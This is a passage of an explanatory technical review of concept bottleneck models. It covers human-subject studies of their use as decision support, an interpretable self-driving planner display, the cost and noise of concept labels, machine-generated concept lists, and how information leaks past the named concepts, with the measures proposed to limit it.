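A simulated expert always knows the right answer and always gives it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested CBMs with real people. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin photographs with help from a model that was right about seven of them. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested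 moves. Some of them saw only the suggestion, others also saw the concepts, and others could also change the concepts with sliders.

Furby and colleagues measured how often people made the right choice and how often they agreed with the model. They took agreement as a sign of trust. Concepts increased people's agreement with the model but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and the team found that the trust was sometimes misplaced. 5 of the 12 dermatology participants and 29 of the 52 blackjack players who had the sliders never made a correction.

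The blackjack study had 13 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two much larger studies, with 705 participants in total after exclusions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar kinds of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right, and the model was wrong about two of the ten.

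Bogani and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four levels of support. Participants with editable concepts could switch any of the six concepts on or off and see the prediction update.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

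On the emails, all three kinds of support beat no support, and the differences among them were not significant. On the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, while the group that saw only the answer did not. However, the difference between seeing only the answer and also seeing the concepts was not significant, which weakens the evidence that concepts helped. Merely seeing concepts helped most clearly on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

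People mostly used the switches as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For the emails, where whether a message applies time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. Sparrow judgements with at least one edit were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest. There was no such difference for the emails.

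About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow study, accuracy in that group rose to 86%, just significantly above the group that saw only the answer (*p* = 0.049). But the people who edited concepts may have been more careful to begin with, and Bogani and colleagues did not remove careless people from the other group. They argue that selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same exclusion made no difference for the emails. It could still explain a good part of it, since carefulness may help more with an unfamiliar bird than with a familiar kind of email.

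The sparrow study's design also favoured concepts, because the team chose photographs in which all six were visible and checked their labels by hand. However, the team excluded 38% of its recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the unaided group. If the remaining unaided participants were unusually attentive, the table understates the benefit of support.

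Confidence and trust followed a different pattern from accuracy. Editable concepts made people more confident than no support did about the sparrows, but not about the emails. Overall trust, measured with an eight-item questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups that had a model. But in both studies, people who actually edited concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answers. They had seen the system misread features such as chests and eyebrows, so slightly less trust may have been appropriate.

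### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

A passenger in a self-driving car mainly needs to know what the car is about to do, and has no answer to correct. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the autonomous-vehicle company Motional published tests of the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which puts a concept layer inside the neural network that plans a car's route. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained it on 130 million labelled driving scenes to recognise concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner must use these concepts when deciding what to do, and a display shows them as the car drives. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that its driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

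Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-author of the research, describes a case in which the team's test car, with a safety driver at the wheel, kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead.

In another case the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked when the car got too close. After learning this, the driver took more care around cyclists.

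The researchers measured how well people could predict the car's behaviour. MIT AeroAstro reports that the explanations helped the safety driver predict it in surprising situations. They also significantly improved predictions in larger online studies, where people without special expertise judged real driving situations from Las Vegas. The cone and the cyclist are vivid cases, but Motional ran the tests on an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, which gave a display more faults to expose than a finished product should have.

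Predicting what a system will do is also different from making good decisions with its help. A safety driver who knows that the planner ignores cyclists can brake early, but someone sorting sparrows might predict every one of the model's mistakes and still not know which sparrow is in the picture. The display covers only the planner, and the emergency brake that saved the cyclist was outside the concept layer. The driver therefore had to infer the brake's role from a stop that the displayed concepts couldn't explain.

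## Where concepts and their labels come from

Before a classic CBM can be trained, someone who knows the subject must list the concepts, and people must label every training example for every concept. A birdwatcher can correct a hooked-bill score only because someone put "hooked bill" on the list and the model learned to score it from labelled photographs.

Labeling 11,788 bird photographs for 112 attributes each takes about 1.3 million labels. At about four cents a label, the price paid for the 2009 face-verification system, those would cost roughly $50,000. The crowd workers actually filled in a form with 312 attributes, which makes about 3.7 million labels.

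Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, argue that the cost of labelling every concept by hand limits how far such models can scale. Koh and colleagues were more hopeful about medicine, because a doctor who is already reading an X-ray can record a few more signs at little extra cost, whereas each additional patient may need an invasive or expensive procedure.

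### Cleaning the labels

The crowd workers who labelled the birds were not birding experts, and they disagreed. For the same species, some recorded a red belly and others a "rufous" (reddish brown) one. So Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled as having black wings, for example, all of them got that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which cut the list from 312 to 112. The 1.3 million labels in the cleaned collection therefore repeat only 22,400 decisions, one for each attribute of each species.

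Majority voting is very good at removing random mistakes. With about 59 photographs per species, the majority would almost never be wrong if each worker independently mislabeled an attribute one time in five. Voting does not correct mistakes that most workers share, such as calling a rufous belly red.

The vote also erases real differences between photographs. Male red-winged blackbirds are black and females are streaked brown, but the vote gives both the same plumage labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions for sex, age and parts that are out of view. The collection records which parts are visible in each photograph, but they used that information only when testing corrections, not in training. A photograph that hides the belly is therefore still labelled with a belly colour. The network can match that label only by working out the colour from the rest of the picture, in effect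 by recognising the species first.

The X-ray labels do vary from image to image, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* points out, but they have gaps. Radiologists recorded most of the signs only for people who met the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else, so "no bone spur" can mean that nobody looked for one. They also dropped 8 of the 18 available signs, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. The network had too few examples to learn them, and including them made its severity predictions worse. In both collections, then, the concept labels depended partly on what the model was meant to predict, since the species determined a bird's attributes and a low arthritis grade determined many of the zeros.

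### What wrong labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from labelling errors by adding errors on purpose. They followed the original bird set-up and flipped each concept label, from present to absent or the reverse, with a fixed probability. In the same runs, they randomly changed species labels with that probability.

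| Labels flipped | Concepts right | Species right | Species right after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Label noise of 10% lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. Nearly all of the loss came from errors in the concept labels, since wrong species labels alone did little harm. Park and colleagues attribute that small effect to the linear label predictor, which is too simple to memorise individual wrong labels. Accuracy on a collection of animal photographs fell less, from 86.5% to 82.3% at 20% noise and to 41.9% at 40%.

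Species accuracy collapses while average concept accuracy falls much less, probably because the errors are concentrated in the concepts that most influence the species prediction. For Le Conte's sparrow, about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than the average. At 40% noise, the model predicted these vulnerable concepts correctly only 39.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy on the others stayed at 98.6%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all among the vulnerable ones.

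Park and colleagues suspect that flipped labels harm rare concepts most, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose 10 of 100 photographs show a hooked bill, and a fifth of the labels flip. Eight of the 10 hooked bills keep the right label, but 18 of the other 90 birds are now labeled "hooked" too. Only eight of the 26 photographs labeled "hooked" then show a hooked bill.

Corrections at test time can't fully repair a model trained on noisy labels. With 40% noise, entering the true value of every concept raised accuracy to only 53.1%, below the 74.3% that the cleanly trained model reached without corrections, because the label predictor had also learned poor weights. Some informative attributes had lost nearly all their weight, and irrelevant ones had gained weight.

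Park and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the network towards weights where small changes barely raise the loss. At 20% noise, it increased accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. In the second, an expert corrects the model's least certain concept predictions. Ten such corrections raised the figure to 85.1%. At 40% noise, the two remedies together reached only 12.4% accuracy.

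Random flips are a harsh and somewhat artificial test, because the majority vote would have removed most of them and real annotators make errors that resemble one another. Still, the experiment shows that Koh and colleagues had good reason to clean the labels, even though this meant labeling every crow's wings the same way.

### Handing the work to other models

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a CBM with 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, a standard collection of images of everyday objects, without using any human concept labels. ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, so labelling every concept on each image by hand would take more than 4.5 billion labels, or about $180 million at four cents per label.

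"Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models" asked GPT-3, a language model, for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For the birds, it used only the first question. It then deleted phrases of more than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name or to another phrase, and phrases that CLIP matched poorly to the training images. A phrase that merely restates the class name would not explain a prediction.

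CLIP supplied the scores. It turns each image and each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well they match. Oikarinen and colleagues took an existing image network, left it unchanged, and trained a linear layer on top with one unit per phrase. Training adjusted each unit until its outputs across the training images followed CLIP's scores for its phrase, which means maximising

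similarity = (*q*³ · *p*³) / (‖*q*³‖ ‖*p*³‖).

Here *q* lists the unit's output for every training image and *p* lists CLIP's scores, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each entry is cubed separately, so a value three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while a value one standard deviation above stays at 1. The result therefore depends mainly on how well the unit's outputs agree with CLIP's scores for the strongest matches. Units whose outputs still agreed poorly with CLIP's scores on held-out images were dropped, along with their phrases.

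Finally, they fitted a sparse label predictor, in which most weights are exactly zero. The loss includes a penalty that is almost entirely the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a weight stays non-zero only if it reduces the classification error by more than it adds to the penalty. Each class kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights, few enough for a person to read. The ImageNet model scored 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network and 74.4% for a sparse classifier without concepts. The team also made five small edits to the model's weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on held-out images but made 17 others wrong.

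Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, took a similar route with LaBo. They generated 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, used a second language model to split them into shorter phrases, and deleted the class names. To choose among the phrases, they gave each one a discriminability score,

*D*(*c*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is class *y*'s share of the phrase's average CLIP scores. With two classes, a phrase that matches both equally well scores −0.69, and one with a 90–10 split scores −0.33, so the selection favours the second. Another term rewards variety, so that the list doesn't fill up with ten versions of "brown wings".

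LaBo feeds CLIP's match scores directly to a linear label predictor, without training a concept predictor. The label predictor's weights for each class start out higher on the phrases GPT-3 proposed for that class. This initialization helps most when training examples are scarce. Averaged over 11 image collections, LaBo scored 63.4% with one training image per class, against 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. With all the training data, LaBo scored 85.7%, slightly below the classifier's 87.4%.

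CLIP scores a phrase against the whole picture, so a yellow flower can produce a high score for "yellow breast". VLG-CBM, introduced in 2024, addresses this with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the detector looks for each phrase and draws a box around anything it finds. VLG-CBM discards weak detections, turns the rest into present-or-absent labels, and trains a concept layer on them. It can also train the layer on the contents of the boxes alone, which makes the layer less likely to rely on the background.

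| Model | Source of the concept list | Source of the concept labels | Outside model needed for each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic CBM | Experts | People | None |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | CLIP scores | None |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | None; CLIP scores the concepts directly | CLIP |
| VLG-CBM | A language model | Grounding DINO | None |

Each substitute spares people from writing lists and labelling images, but inherits the weaknesses of the models used instead. Oikarinen and colleagues warned that GPT-3 can miss important concepts, and they still recommended human labels for medical images, where CLIP may perform poorly. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that such lists are usually made without considering the images or the encoder. The lists may omit what varies in a particular collection, or include distinctions the encoder can't detect. Its method therefore extracts recurring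 features from the images first, then uses a multimodal language model to name them.

### Testing the machine-made concepts

Some of the generated phrases are plainly wrong. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" in the filtered bird lists published for the three methods. One LaBo phrase concerned the painter Grandma Moses. Others described real birds but nothing visible, such as a "loud, rasping voice". A score for that phrase can help identify a species, but the photograph contains no sound, so the score must reflect something else. Such phrases may be a minority, since human evaluators in Yang and colleagues' study found LaBo's concepts largely understandable, visual and factual.

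Debole and colleagues tested the labels separately from the lists by giving every method the same human-written list and comparing the machine labels with the human ones. They used the birds, celebrity faces, and computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes. Besides CLIP and Grounding DINO, they tested LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. In the table, precision is the share of a machine's "present" labels that match the human ones, and recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the machine found.

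| Source of labels | Birds: precision / recall | Faces: precision / recall | Shapes: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The poor results on shapes are surprising, because "red wall" is a much easier concept than "buff nape". Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn scenes differ too much from the photographs these models learned from. LLaVA's results on the birds may overstate how well it recognises attributes in a picture, since each question began by naming the species. The model could answer partly from what it had learned about the species, much as the majority vote labels a bird's belly even when the picture doesn't show it. All three labellers were small by current standards, and Debole and colleagues expected larger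 ones to do better but need much more computation.

Accuracy on the task is little evidence that a model's concepts are right, because models trained on poor concept labels sometimes predicted well. On the faces, where the task was to predict the recorded gender, all the models trained on machine labels matched or beat the CBM trained on human labels, although their concept scores were much less accurate. On the shapes, the label-free CBM was nearly as good as the human-labelled one at detecting a red pill, again with far worse concept scores.

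Wrong concepts are easier to notice when someone tries to use them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests concept corrections on an artificial task about robots. In one comparison, a CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 91.8% when a perfect source corrected at most one uncertain concept per robot, but fell slightly, to 83.9%, when a language model made the corrections. Most models in the benchmark improved when the corrections applied to the true concepts, but some got worse when the concept list had been generated automatically.

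### Why random words can work

Tapli and colleagues built linear models that used random strings of letters and Roman-law terms as concepts. The models stayed accurate, but their explanations were useless. For example, one model's explanation for a photograph began with the concept "psybxtfoxqxlw".

Such a list can work because CLIP turns any string into an embedding, even a meaningless one. The score for a random string measures how closely an image's embedding aligns with an arbitrary direction. One score gives little information, but several hundred together locate the image in the embedding space quite precisely, much as distances from enough landmarks locate a house. The label predictor can then use these locations to separate the classes, whether or not the strings mean anything.

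If there are at least as many concepts as numbers in the encoder's output, a second linear layer can generally undo the first and reproduce any linear classifier on the encoder. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on top of an encoder that outputs 2,048 numbers, so only the sparsity of its label predictor prevents this. When there are fewer concepts than encoder outputs, some information is lost and the choice of concepts begins to matter. Consistent with this, Debole and colleagues found that limiting the three methods to the 112 bird attributes gave lower accuracy than in the original papers, which had used hundreds or thousands of phrases.

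Tapli and colleagues proposed a way to check a list of concepts before training. They convert an image's concept scores into shares that add up to 1 and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts take most of the total. Relevant lists should give low entropy, because only a few phrases fit any one picture, while random strings all fit about equally badly. The check can weed out irrelevant phrases, such as ones about Roman law, but it can't confirm that the score for "yellow breast" responds to yellow breasts, since a score can respond selectively to the wrong thing.

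### What a few hundred labelled images can do

People can improve on machine labels by labelling only a fraction of the images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, kept a ready-made image encoder but replaced its concept labels with a small number of human ones. Their model, VH-CBM, starts with 40 labelled images and adds 60 more in each of five rounds. The total of 340 is 7% of the bird training set and 0.71% of the shapes training set.

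A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from nearby known ones, spreads these labels to all the other images. A labelled image's influence on another falls with the distance *d* between their embeddings, according to the factor exp(−*d*²/2ρ²), where the length ρ is learned for each concept. The factor is 0.61 at distance ρ and 0.01 at 3ρ. A photograph close to labelled photographs of birds with hooked bills gets a high hooked-bill score, while one far from any labelled photograph gets an uncertain score. The model uses that uncertainty to pick which concepts people should label next. A linear label predictor then learns from the scores for the whole training set.

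The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible value, so rare values count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Images with human concept labels | Shapes: answer / concepts | Skin: answer / concepts | Birds: answer / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic CBM | All | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Classic CBM | 340 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.70 |
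| LaBo | None | 0.76 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.56 |
| Label-free CBM | None | 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | None | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP | 340 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3 | 340 | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.88 / 0.89 |

With 340 labelled images, VH-CBM scored concepts more accurately than all three methods that used no labelled images, and on the skin and bird images it roughly matched or beat a classic CBM trained on every label. Its confidence scores were also far more trustworthy, since close to 80% of the concepts it scored at 0.8 were present. This makes it easier to decide which scores a person should check. Labelling 340 bird images takes at most about 38,000 labels, which would cost about $1,500 at the 2009 price.

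Two of these tests are easier than they look. The skin "concepts" are seven types of lesion, and the task is to predict whether a lesion is malignant, which largely follows from its type. The 112 bird attributes normally use species-wide labels from the majority vote, so the labels are easy to spread if the encoder places birds of the same species close together. Attributes that vary from one photograph to the next would be a harder test.

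The best bird results came with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without text and unrelated to the detector Grounding DINO. With that encoder, VH-CBM uses no machine-made concept labels. It uses DINOv3 only to judge which images are similar, and the meaning of each concept comes entirely from the people who labelled the 340 images. On the faces and the skin photographs, a plain linear classifier trained on DINOv3's output and a similar number of labelled images did about as well as the Gaussian process, or slightly better. Much of the improvement seems to come from pairing a good encoder with reliable labels, so a developer who can get a few hundred labelled images may not need a more elaborate method.

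## Information that slips past the named concepts

A concept score can contain more than its name suggests, even when the concept labels are accurate. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and tiny differences in it can carry information about the species that is unrelated to the concept. Researchers call it leakage when the label predictor uses this extra information.

Suppose species A and species B both have black wings and match on every other concept in the list. A label predictor given the true concepts can only guess between the two species. But suppose the concept predictor *g* scores "black wing" at 0.70 in photographs of A and 0.71 in photographs of B. A linear label predictor can multiply the score by 800 and subtract 564, which gives −4 for A and +4 for B. If it uses the result as B's logit minus A's, softmax gives the right species a probability of 98%.

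Joint training encourages this trick because it greatly reduces the label loss. Guessing between two species gives a label loss of 0.69, and the trick cuts it to 0.02. Moving the black-wing score by a hundredth changes the concept loss by only about 0.01. Concept accuracy doesn't change, since 0.70 and 0.71 both count as "present".

The trick fails when someone corrects the concept. If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black by entering 1, B's lead becomes 236. The model then picks B for every photograph, including those of A, even though the birdwatcher is right about the wings.

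Scores like these are soft: *f* receives a number between 0 and 1 (or a logit). In a hard CBM, *f* receives only yes or no, so both birds get "yes" and the difference between their scores disappears. Leakage also helps much less when the list of concepts is complete. If A had a hooked bill, B had a straight one, and "hooked bill" were on the list, *f* could separate the species by bill shape, and the extra hundredth would add almost nothing.

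### Early evidence

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) looked for leakage by using saliency maps to check which parts of a photograph affect each score. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg. The independently trained model had the same fault as the joint one, so pressure from the species labels cannot be the only cause. Giving every bird of a species the same concept labels probably contributes too. The paper also acknowledges that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps are weak evidence.

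Its other experiment is more convincing. The team trained X-ray models with only one concept each and compared them with a label predictor that received that concept's true value. The predictor's typical severity error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single unit meant to represent one sign of arthritis therefore carried most of the information the network could detect about severity. The sequential models' errors were much closer to those of the true-value predictor, though slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts.

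Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that *g*'s scores can leak information about a task even when *g* has never been trained on it. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained *g* on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so knowing them could not help anyone tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a network trained on *g*'s two scores told them apart 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

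Each score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary *g* learned for the concept. Two images that are clearly not a 4 can lie at different distances from that boundary, so the score also indicates roughly where each image lies relative to the others. The label predictor can use that information even when the concept is irrelevant.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested an incomplete list of concepts. They generated data from three independent numbers. A jointly trained model had to decide whether at least two were positive, but had concept labels for only two of them. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two units also carried information about the third number, which could be predicted from either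 unit with an AUC of about 0.75.

Giving the model a spare unit for the missing concept did not fix this. It did not reliably learn the third number, and sometimes learned the first two instead. Training the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) argue that hard CBMs, which resist leakage, are less accurate than soft ones because soft models use leakage to compensate for two weaknesses. The list of concepts may be incomplete, and the concept predictor scores each concept separately, so it cannot represent how concepts are correlated.

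Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a bird's belly is red and a 50% probability that it is rufous. A hard CBM repeatedly draws yes-or-no values at random from these probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. If it draws the two colours separately, half of the draws give a belly that is both red and rufous, or neither, which matches no species. Havasi and colleagues fixed this with an autoregressive predictor, which draws each concept based on those already drawn, so it can rule out "rufous" after drawing "red".

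They tested the models on the full list of 112 bird attributes. This list is complete because the majority vote gives each species its own profile. The concept column shows how often a model got all 112 attributes right, which is a much stricter measure than average accuracy.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
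| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint model almost never described a bird correctly, but it identified the species correctly more often than any other model in the table. The comparison somewhat favors the hard models, which had a two-layer label predictor instead of a linear one and trained for at least 150 passes through the data instead of 60. The autoregressive model took about five times as long to train as a soft model.

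### All of the concept, but not only the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces these results to the training objective. The concept loss requires that each concept be recoverable from its unit, so the unit must contain all the information about that concept, but the loss doesn't prevent it from containing other information too. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss, as long as the concept could be recovered from it. On this view, the bottleneck limits only the number of units, and a real-valued unit can hold a great deal of information.

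In an extreme case from the paper, the task was to name an object's shape in computer-drawn scenes, and the concept list left out the floor and wall colours. The remaining concepts contain very little information about shape. Models that pass on only hard concepts got about 30% right, barely better than guessing among four shapes, while an ordinary CBM got 100%. The CBM's units also contained information about the camera's orientation, which was neither on the list nor useful for the task, so some of the information that gets through is left over from the image.

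### Two leakage scores

Concept accuracy can miss leakage completely, so researchers need a separate measure. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) defines two, both of which use mutual information and entropy. Mutual information, *I*(*a*; *b*), is how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*, and entropy, *H*(*a*), is the total uncertainty about *a*.

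Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the answer, compared with the true concept:

CTL*ᵢ* = max(0, *I*(*ĉᵢ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*cᵢ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*)).

In the example of species A and B, the true value of "black wing" is the same for both, so it doesn't indicate which one is in the picture. But the score, either 0.70 or 0.71, always identifies the species. If the two species are equally common, CTL for that concept is 1, the highest possible value.

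Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other:

ICL*ᵢⱼ* = max(0, *I*(*ĉᵢ*; *ĉⱼ*)/√(*H*(*ĉᵢ*)*H*(*ĉⱼ*)) − *I*(*cᵢ*; *cⱼ*)/√(*H*(*cᵢ*)*H*(*cⱼ*))).

The subtraction accounts for attributes that often occur together, such as black wings and black tails. ICL rises above zero only if the two scores are more closely related than the real attributes are. A model's overall CTL is the average over concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs.

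Parisini and colleagues checked whether the scores predict failed interventions. They gave each model the true value of every concept and measured how far its accuracy fell short of that of a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start. Across many soft and logit CBMs, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall was statistically significant in all eight tests. It ranged from 0.49 on skin photographs to 0.84 on drawn shapes, and was 0.72 on the birds. For ICL, the correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and were significant in five tests. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, correlated less with the shortfall than CTL did in every test, and essentially not at all on the skin photographs.

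A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so CTL is a useful warning but can't replace a direct test of interventions. It does detect differences that don't show up in accuracy. Two models of the drawn shapes both predicted every concept and every answer correctly, but when given the true concepts, one lost nothing and the other fell 67 percentage points short.

A low leakage score can also mislead, because a model can get one by not using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* computed CTL and ICL for four types of concept model, and the lowest scores by far, 0.0017 and 0.0000, went to a model that predicts the label directly from the image.

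Using the two scores, Parisini and colleagues identified several causes of leakage, including training with a low λ and passing on logits instead of probabilities. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. A label predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the concept scores came to encode the combinations that *f* could not compute. If a linear *f* chosen for its readable weights is too simple for the task, those weights may therefore apply to scores that no longer measure the named concepts.

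### Concept embedding models

Some models make room for extra information on purpose. A concept embedding model (CEM), a design from 2022, replaces each concept's single score with a vector, a list of perhaps 16 numbers. For every image and every concept, the network produces one vector for "present", *ĉᵢ*⁺, and one for "absent", *ĉᵢ*⁻. It also computes an ordinary score *ĉᵢ* from the pair and uses it to mix them:

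*ĉᵢ*ʷ = *ĉᵢ* *ĉᵢ*⁺ + (1 − *ĉᵢ*) *ĉᵢ*⁻.

The label predictor *f* receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts. If a birdwatcher enters 1 for "black wing", the model uses only the "present" vector for that concept. During training, the model randomly replaces some scores with their true values, so that *f* learns to respond to corrections.

The concept loss applies only to the score *ĉᵢ*, so the vectors can hold anything else that helps with the task. The two "black wing" vectors also differ from one photograph to the next, so even after a correction they can carry information about the species. This extra information is why CEMs are accurate. The concepts can't account for most of that accuracy because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, CEMs trained on the birds with up to 90% of the concepts removed were about as accurate as those trained with all of them.

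Stronger concept training reduces leakage in an ordinary CBM, but Parisini and colleagues found that in CEMs it moved interconcept leakage from the scores into the vectors. They also found what they call alignment leakage on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset. Corrections during training always select the vector that matches the truth, so the network can do well by putting more information about the species into that vector than into the other. A later correction then helps partly because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means. CEMs can therefore respond very well to corrections and still leak heavily.

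### Remedies and their costs

Hard concepts are the most direct remedy. In a hard CBM that averages over random draws, moving one concept's probability from 0.70 to 0.71 can change the probability of any species by at most 0.01, so the trick with species A and B no longer works. However, hard concepts lower accuracy whenever the list is incomplete, and they still let some extra information through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together record a good deal about an image, much as the answers to a few dozen arbitrary questions can identify a person.

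Independent training prevents *f* from learning to use the extra decimals. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* suggested that it may be the only one of the three original schemes that works as CBMs are meant to. But it also loses accuracy when concepts are missing. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independent CBM identified 47.6% of the birds.

#### Penalising extra information

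Another approach adds a term to the loss that penalizes leakage directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a minimal CBM, in which this term pulls each unit towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, whatever else is in the image. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit. The difference between scores of 0.70 and 0.71 is about 0.05 in logits, so the noise masks it.

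On the drawn scenes, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about the missing colours, and accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. According to the paper, this drop is not a flaw, because the lost accuracy had never come from the concepts. On the birds, with about half the attribute groups left out, the strongest penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The leakage estimate fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, a change not much larger than the variation between runs. On a collection of everyday photographs, the leakage estimate fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The method clearly works on simple drawings, but the evidence that it works on real photographs is weak.

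Galliamov and colleagues report a better outcome from their information penalty, with much less leakage and higher accuracy. The two results are compatible because Galliamov and colleagues did not withhold concepts to create a gap, and a model with a complete concept list loses little by giving up leaked information. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* penalises concepts-task leakage and reports a 30% reduction, from 0.208 to 0.145. Interconcept leakage also fell, although the penalty did not target it.

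#### Limiting the number of concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grows with the number of random concepts, which fits the accuracy that Tapli and colleagues got from long lists of irrelevant phrases. A developer can therefore reduce leakage by shortening the concept list or letting only a few concepts count towards each class, as the sparse label predictor in the label-free CBM does. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the flat list with a hierarchy of bottlenecks.

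A short list of concepts protects only against leakage of information that a model picks up incidentally. The one-concept X-ray models leaked heavily because joint training had shaped their single unit to predict severity. Shortening the list also makes it less complete, so leaked information improves predictions more.

#### Giving the extra information its own path

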